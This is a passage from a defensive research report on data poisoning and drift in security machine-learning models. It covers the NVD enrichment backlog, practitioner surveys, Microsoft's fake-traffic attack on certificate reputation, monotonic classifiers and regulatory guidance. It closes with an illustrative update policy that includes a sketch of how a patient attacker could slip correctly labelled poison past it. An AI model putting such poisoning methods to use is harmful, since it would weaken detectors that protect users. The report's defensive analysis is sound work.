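Curated data can also fail without an attacker. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, automatically imports new records from the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities within about an hour. Analysts then enrich each record, as NIST calls it, by adding checked details such as a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products, which security tools use to find vulnerable software. Anyone who trains a model on the NVD, or has a model search it, can use the raw record immediately or wait for the enriched one.

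Analysts for the National Vulnerability Database generally kept up with new records until their contract lapsed in February 2024. Processing then virtually stopped, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NIST signed a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. That would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST had never processed more than 5,000, and the new team was not fully trained until November. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

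The lapse started the backlog, and a rising number of new records kept it growing. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but 48,171 new ones arrived. In April 2026, NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that the backlog was still increasing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

The same day, NIST (2026) announced that it would stop trying to enrich every record. It now prioritizes vulnerabilities that meet certain criteria and labels the others "lowest priority". It also moved backlogged records published before 1 March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category. Moving them shortens the active queue without anyone checking the records, so a later backlog figure may not be comparable with the earlier 27,000.

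In August 2026, NIST asked for advice on automating more of the work on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), with responses due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In response, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. By 18 November, the year's CVE disclosures had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), more than twice the 2025 total and far above the inspector general's projection of just over 60,000.

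Submissions in the first quarter had risen by only about a third, so most of the increase must have come later, unless the two counts include different records. Even at 5,000 records a month, analysts could have enriched only about half of the 100,000. On 1 December, Jericho (2026) still listed slow additions, conflicting information and missing vulnerabilities in *VDB Woes* as the most common complaints about vulnerability databases. He named analysis time, and therefore team size, as one of the databases' two biggest problems.

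Attackers often exploit vulnerabilities before analysts have finished checking them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, and federal agencies have two weeks to fix each one. Between February 2024 and December 2025, CISA identified 226 exploited vulnerabilities that NIST had not yet analysed. The Office of Inspector General considered one weekday a reasonable time to analyse them, and found that NIST took longer for 34%, or about 77. NIST maintains that it has always given these vulnerabilities priority, which may be true, since analysts can put a record first in the queue and still finish it late.

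Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between a patch and exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. These figures cover only exploitation that Mandiant knew about and predate the latest AI tools, but they suggest that a waiting period of several weeks would often be too long for vulnerability data.

Enrichment did not guarantee consistent labels, either. The inspector general had three security specialists rate a sample of vulnerabilities, with two specialists independently rating each vulnerability. Their full ratings matched for only 8 of 69 vulnerabilities, or 12%. That figure overstates the disagreement because each rating has eight parts. If two specialists agreed on each part 77% of the time, independently of the other parts, they would agree on all eight about 12% of the time. NIST replied that its own analysts train for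 several months and double-check every score. Even so, a model trained on these scores may learn one analyst's judgement on points where another would disagree.

The evaluation documents late and inconsistent data. It does not identify a model that gave a wrong answer because of them.

### New threats and hasty updates

It is hard to prove that a deployed detector missed a threat because the detector was out of date. Someone would have to retrain the same detector on newer data and show that it then caught the threat. Otherwise, the miss could be due to a clever disguise or a weakness the detector had from the start.

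Bursztein describes a case in which Google had no earlier examples to learn from. When the price of bitcoin rose above $10,000 in late 2017, criminals used stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud. Google had not foreseen how large the problem would become. An anomaly detector recognised the activity because mining sharply changes how a computer uses its resources. The case shows how a second type of detector can compensate for missing training data, though Bursztein doesn't say how much mining went unnoticed first.

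A rapid update can also cause great damage without hostile data or any retraining. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file that its software would use to recognise newly observed attack methods. The software expected 20 values, but the file made it read a twenty-first, and the resulting memory error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program had a fault and failed to catch the problem, and the company had not released the file to a small group first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Testing the update on real machines and releasing it in stages would probably have prevented this, but better vetting of training data would not have.

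### Why nobody can calculate an attack rate

Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, checked analyst reports and surveys and found no figure for how common poisoning is. Companies have reasons to keep such attacks private, since a public account can worry customers and reveal to attackers which methods the company detects. Many companies may also have failed to notice an attack, especially if it affected only one program or one competitor's email.

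The known cases can be misleading because companies can only disclose the attempts they notice. Suppose attackers make 50 crude attempts and 50 subtle ones, and companies notice 40 of the crude attempts but only two of the subtle ones. Even if the companies publish everything they notice, about 95% of the published attempts will be crude. These numbers are invented, but the known cases are likely to overrepresent crude attempts, because mass reports and sudden waves of uploads are easier to see than a few well-made files.

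The Gmail attacks come closest to providing a rate. Four large attempts in roughly two months would amount to about 24 a year. But Bursztein may have chosen those months because they contained clear examples, and he gives no figure for smaller attempts or for those Google missed.

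## How practitioners handle the choice: surveys, company accounts and official guidance

Companies seldom disclose attacks on their models, but their staff may describe these attacks anonymously. Researchers have therefore interviewed and surveyed practitioners to find out whether they worry about poisoning and whether they have experienced it.

### What practitioners fear and what they have seen

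For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. The researchers, who all worked at Microsoft, went through a list of attacks and asked each organisation which one would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, four chose backdoors and only two chose evasion. The published answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so at least one count is wrong.

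Few of these organisations had acted on their worries. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their models, and only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first because of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. One financial company mentioned Tay when explaining its concern, so the ranking may reflect publicity about Tay more than the organisations' own experience. The researchers also excluded changes in data from the study, so it cannot show whether organisations feared poisoned models more than outdated ones.

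Of the 139 practitioners surveyed for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), 24 (17.3%) reported that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but their descriptions were often vague or concerned something else, such as a data breach. Only five descriptions fitted an attack on a model, and two of those were poisoning. One respondent wrote briefly about systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other described employees of a partner company who were supposed to make training data trustworthy by checking and labelling it, but who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

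Another respondent described a malware model that performed worse than its predecessor because one malware family was too common in its training data. A badly configured filter, not an attack, had caused the imbalance. Anyone who saw only the new model's results could easily have suspected poisoning.

These respondents chose to take part, and Grosse and colleagues found many of them through personal contacts and online communities. Nine people who looked at the questionnaire declined because they knew too little, had no experience of the topic or thought it irrelevant, and one declined because of confidentiality. The survey overstates how common attacks are if people without experience of them tend to stay away, but understates it if companies with something to hide do. Even in a random sample of 139, two reports of poisoning would be compatible with a true share from about 0.2% to 5%. Only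 15 respondents worked in IT security, so the survey provides even weaker evidence about security models.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and asked who could access their data. About 72% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 7% said that it was public. Yet among respondents whose data was closed to outsiders, at least 42% had taken some of it from public sources, and 10% had taken more than three quarters from such sources. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, so they also depended on data they had not chosen.

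Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often credit attackers with too much access. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers they compared, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data. Respondents typically took either none or a large part of their data from public sources, so shares between 10% and 30% were rare. The criticism applies to attacks meant to make a model worse overall, but much less to the attack that got detectors to flag TikTok, which needed 0.015% of the training data.

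Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents how easily they could detect an attack. The answers clustered around the middle of a scale from 1 to 100, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative. If practitioners cannot judge whether they would notice poisoning, a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

None of the three surveys reports how often companies retrain their models or how long they hold new data first. A more recent interview study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), also focuses on other questions, such as whether people's backgrounds affect their concern and whether time and money affect the adoption of security measures. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many resulted from failures to follow established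 security and privacy practices. They found little scientific work on which practices are best against direct attacks on AI. The main evidence on update schedules and safeguards is what security companies have written about themselves.

### How security companies keep their protection current

Company accounts are partly advertising, and the figures below are the companies' own. The accounts agree on why models need maintenance. Elastic's *Beware Steep Decline* attributes the decline of security models to constantly changing malware. Krisiloff (2019) wrote in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* that the first training run was only the start of the work at the security company FireEye, and that maintaining models was a large continuing cost.

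Companies can respond to a new threat before they retrain anything. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes using models on customers' computers together with models on the company's servers. Microsoft claims that they protected all of the more than a thousand potential victims attacked in the first half hour of a new malware campaign. Its *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how the company handles a suspicious new sample. Its systems run the file in isolation, record what it does, and give that record to models that also consider the file's contents. The company says this produced protection against the Bad Rabbit ransomware in 14 minutes. Both are success stories that Microsoft chose to tell, so they don't show how often the process fails.

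Once a company knows that a file is malicious, it can also add a signature or block a web address. The team can then update a narrow list within minutes and a broad model over days or weeks. The CrowdStrike failure showed that the fast updates need testing too.

Microsoft has also described an attempt to poison its training data. In their talk *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Parikh, Stewart and Treit (2018) reported that attackers sent artificial traffic to build up the reputation of a digital certificate, which identifies a program's publisher. The attackers had guessed that time, traffic and certificates influenced Microsoft's models. According to Black Hat's summary of the talk (2018), attackers sent this kind of false data to make the classifier treat malware as harmless.

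The attack first showed up as an unusually large share of traffic that the models could not classify. Microsoft's team added models that used other features, filtered out the fake traffic and removed it from the training data. This case is better evidence of deliberate poisoning than the altered ransomware on VirusTotal, because the company could examine the traffic in its own system. But Parikh and colleagues do not say how much the attack had changed the models' verdicts before the team found it.

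Their slides describe two routine safeguards. The team watches incoming reports for anomalies before training, and it keeps the proportions of malicious and harmless examples fixed. A fixed mix prevents a flood of fake harmless files from swamping the malicious ones, but it does not reduce the attacker's share of the harmless examples. If 100,000 of a million harmless reports are fake and the team samples 50,000 of them, about 5,000 of those will still be fake. The slides don't mention a limit on how much training data any one customer or certificate may supply.

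Parikh and colleagues also tested a model on data from after its training period and then on an hour of live data. They repeated the live test after removing known leaks, which are features that give away the correct answer during testing.

| Test | Malware caught | Alarms that were right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later data | 9% | 13% | 98.4% |
| One hour of live data | 92% | 97% | 98.1% |
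| Live data, known leaks removed | 82% | 95% | 96.7% |

Overall accuracy was almost useless as a release test. It was highest when the model caught only 9% of the malware, because malware made up about 1% of that test. A program that never raised an alarm would have scored 98.9%. The slides give no reason for the large gap between the first two results, but the leaks account for ten percentage points of the live detection rate. A team that relied only on a quick live trial would have overestimated its model.

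Microsoft combined many models that used different features, training methods and training data. When the team added ten fake models that gave random answers, the share of malware caught fell only from 96.2% to 95.8%, which shows that a few useless models do little harm to the combination. But if several real models were trained on the same poisoned data, it could push them all in the same direction, unlike random answers.

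A retrained model can cause trouble even when it is as accurate as the old one or better, because it may make different mistakes. Suppose two versions each misjudge 1% of a million files. If they make entirely different mistakes, they disagree on 20,000 files, and the new version misjudges 10,000 files, whether customers' programs or threats, that the old one judged correctly. Running the new version beside the old one, without letting it block anything, exposes these disagreements before they affect customers.

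Companies say less about how they decide that an update is ready. OPSWAT's *Continuous Threat Intelligence Pipeline* promises continuous improvement under strict standards for data quality, label confidence and release readiness. Gen, the company behind Norton and Avast, runs four-week public trials with more than 10,000 users before it releases a new product version in stages. It introduces new features in the first week and spends the other three testing and stabilising them. That schedule is for product versions, and it would be far too slow for a new signature.

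### Models that ignore signs of harmlessness

In 2019, Microsoft reported that it was using monotonic models, in which harmless content never lowers a file's score. The Android detector MalSets follows the same principle. The following invented scores compare a monotonic model with an ordinary one on ransomware whose author has signed it with a stolen certificate and filled it with text from a computer game. Both models block any file that scores more than 2.5.

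| Feature | Ordinary model | Monotonic model |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypts many files | +3 | +3 |
| Has scrambled code | +1 | +1 |
| Has a valid digital signature | −2 | 0 |
| Contains text from a popular game | −1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 0.5 | 4 |

Only the monotonic model blocks the ransomware. But the small firm's backup tool also encrypts files and has scrambled code. With its valid signature, the tool scores 2 on the ordinary model and passes, but it scores 4 on the monotonic model, which blocks it. To avoid such false alarms, a team has to raise the threshold and miss more malware. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018), the research that inspired Microsoft's models, calls this loss of performance "the cost of security".

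Microsoft accepts the same tradeoff. Its monotonic models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it runs both. It introduced the first monotonic model in late 2018 and had three in use by the time of its account. It claims that one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught.

Monotonic models also rule out the clean-label backdoors described earlier, because adding a pattern to a file can't make these models rate it as less malicious, whatever data they were trained on. As with MalSets, an attacker could still weaken them by putting features typical of malware into harmless files.

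### What the 2025 joint guidance asks for

In May 2025, six agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), which advises organisations on the data they use to train and run AI systems. It covers all kinds of AI, so it contains no schedule for updating malware detectors. It recommends using only authoritative sources "to the extent possible" and regularly updating models with current data. The newest malware rarely comes from an authoritative source, so security teams need some way to follow both recommendations, and several of the agencies' controls help with this.

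| Control | What it allows a team to do | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record of where data came from and who changed it | Accept new sources and later withdraw everything that a bad one supplied | A decoy from a source that nobody suspects |
| Checks whenever new data or user feedback enters | Hold new data to the same standard as the original training data | Poison with correct labels |
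| Hashes and digital signatures | Detect changes made after the team accepted a file | A file that was hostile on arrival |
| Filtering before every training run | Remove suspicious examples | Poison that resembles ordinary files |
| Several different models | Limit how many models a poisoned example affects | Poison in data that the models share |
| Monitoring of inputs and outputs | Notice when a model needs an update | A backdoor that nobody has used yet |

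Filtering needs the most care in malware detection. The agencies advise organisations to use anomaly detection to remove suspicious data before training, but this would also remove many new malware families unless analysts checked the flagged files first.

If only a few examples are poisoned, the agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber them. This makes sense for an attack whose damage depends on the share of data that is poisoned. It would probably do little against backdoors like those that Souly and colleagues planted in language models later in 2025.

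The agencies want developers of third-party models to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. This certification can exclude datasets with published problems, but it doesn't protect against poison that nobody has discovered.

### Whether the speed of a change reveals an attack

The agencies say that slow changes in a model's data or performance are more likely to come from drift than from poisoning, while abrupt and dramatic changes more likely mean that someone is trying to compromise the model. They reason that attackers often want quick and significant effects.

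Gradual poisoning is an exception. In the *Antidote* experiments, an attacker who raised traffic by 5% a week had a 50% chance of hiding a flood after three weeks. A team that investigated only weekly rises of more than 10% would never have looked at this traffic, even if the attacker had continued for 15 weeks and more than doubled it. Attackers who know the threshold have a reason to raise traffic slowly enough to stay below it.

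Harmless causes can also produce abrupt changes. The agencies' list of causes of drift includes three that can happen overnight: a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, a type of malware that the model has never seen, and a company merger that changes who uses which files. In the time-ordered test on Windows files, missed malware also jumped within a single month, with no known attempt at poisoning.

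The rule can still be useful for setting priorities. Suppose a team sees 1,000 noticeable changes, of which attackers cause 50, and 80% of the attacks and 30% of the other changes are abrupt.

| | Caused by attackers | Other causes | Share caused by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt changes | 40 | 285 | 12% |
| Gradual changes | 10 | 665 | 1.5% |

With these invented numbers, an abrupt change is eight times as likely as a gradual one to be an attack, so the team should check abrupt changes first. But seven out of eight abrupt changes are harmless, so blocking them all would delay many updates that the team needs. Accepting every gradual change would let through ten attacks, a fifth of the total. The team should compare new data with a fixed older reference as well as with last week's data, because small changes add up.

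### NIST, OWASP and the EU AI Act

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning helps a team decide which attacker it is defending against. According to *WAPP* (2026), the taxonomy organises the field by attackers' goals, capabilities, knowledge and adaptation. A malware team might worry about a competitor who wants one program blocked, can upload files but not edit labels, knows some common detection features, and will change tactics if the first attempt fails. Against this attacker, a test that includes the threatened program is more useful than another measurement of average accuracy.

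*WAPP* applies this approach to a firewall that learns from live web traffic which requests to allow. It measures how much poisoned traffic it takes to make the learning unsafe by recording the attacks that get through and the bad entries on the list of allowed requests. It then tests whether filtering out untrusted traffic before learning reduces the harm.

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. Its *Development-time threats* points out that continual learning on data from live use brings training data into the operating environment, where more people and programs may be able to reach it. OWASP recommends separate storage areas for external data, data from live use, data preparation and training, with access limited to those who need it. It also recommends logs that reveal suspicious changes to data, checks that nobody has altered a model, and release tools that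 can restore an earlier version.

The same advice covers language models that look up documents. OWASP argues that a document collection influences a model's answers much as training data does, and so needs the same protection. If a security assistant searches a live threat feed, its owner should control who can add to the feed and keep a record of changes. These measures make tampering inside the organisation harder, but they cannot show whether an outside report was true when it arrived.

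Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. If such a system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. A detector that trains on its own mistaken verdicts would create such a feedback loop. Providers must also take measures against data poisoning and evasion "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider that qualification crucial, because their 2023 survey showed that outsiders' access differs greatly between systems.

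Most security tools fall outside Article 15 because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary malware detectors, spam filters or intrusion detectors. The list does include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. But recital 55, in the Act's introductory text, which guides its interpretation, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A malware detector at a power company is therefore not high-risk merely because of where it runs. A model that shuts down a water plant's pumps when sensor readings become dangerous could be high-risk, even if it also detects intruders. A tool that judges employees' behaviour to find insider threats might be too, since the list covers some systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

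These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery.

### An illustrative update policy for a malware detector

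The following policy is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are assumptions, not tested recommendations. A company retrains its detector every month on 300,000 files, half of them malicious. Its analysts can check 1,600 files a month. The delay in the table is the minimum time between receiving a file and training on it.

| Source | Trust | Delay | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
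| The company's own analysts | High | None beyond the monthly cycle | Training, signatures and the trusted test set |
| Known publishers that send signed programs directly | High for origin, medium for content | 14 days | Training as harmless, with at most 1% of the harmless files from any one publisher |
| Other security companies | Medium | 30 days | Training as malicious if the file also misbehaves in isolation; temporary signatures at once |
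| Customers' computers | Medium | 30 days | Training as harmless if at least 20 unrelated, long-standing customers have the file and no check finds a problem |
| Public uploads | Low | 90 days | Training if antivirus verdicts agree on days 60 and 90, up to 10% of each class |
| Customers' reports of mistakes | Low | Until an analyst confirms them | Choosing files for analysts to check |
| The detector's own verdicts | None | Never used as labels | Choosing files for analysts to check |

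During the delays, the company rescans the files every week, runs a sample of them in isolation, and looks for groups that share an odd pattern. It allows at most three near-copies of any file into each update. The requirement for long-standing customers makes it harder for an attacker to repeat the fake-traffic trick that Microsoft reported.

Analysts devote 800 of their monthly checks to unusual or disputed files, 500 to a random sample, 200 to rechecking the trusted test set and 100 to customers' reports.

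The team stops adding data on the first day of each month. It spends two days training and testing the new model, then runs it beside the old one for seven days without letting it block anything. It then releases the model over three days, first to 1% of customers, then to 10%, then to everyone. At that point, the newest analyst-checked file in the model's training data is 12 days old, and the newest public upload is 102 days old. Both are about a month older when the next model replaces this one.

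The team cancels a release if the new model catches noticeably less malware in the trusted test set, or if it blocks any program on a protected list, which includes programs from small firms as well as famous ones. The team keeps the last three models and the exact data used to train each. If a data source turns out to be hostile, the team can restore an older model the same day and retrain without that source's files.

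Suppose new ransomware appears on 10 March and an analyst confirms it the next day. The company releases a signature in stages that afternoon, but a model trained on the file does not reach all customers until about 13 April. If new variants evade the signature in the meantime, the team can run an extra update, with a two-day trial, that adds only files its analysts have checked. When a customer reports the false alarm on the small firm's backup tool and an analyst confirms it, the company allows that exact version at once. The next monthly update then includes the file, labelled as harmless.

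A patient attacker could still defeat parts of this policy. It allows up to 15,000 harmless files from public uploads, far more than the 300 that would match the poisoned share in the Jigsaw Puzzle experiments. If the attacker makes 300 different programs with correct labels and waits 90 days, many could enter the training data. The company therefore also trains a second model without public uploads and runs it in the background. When malware with the attacker's pattern arrives, the main model may classify it as harmless and the second as malicious, in which case the file goes to an analyst. This works only if the second model detects the malware, and some customers may receive the file before the analyst reviews it.
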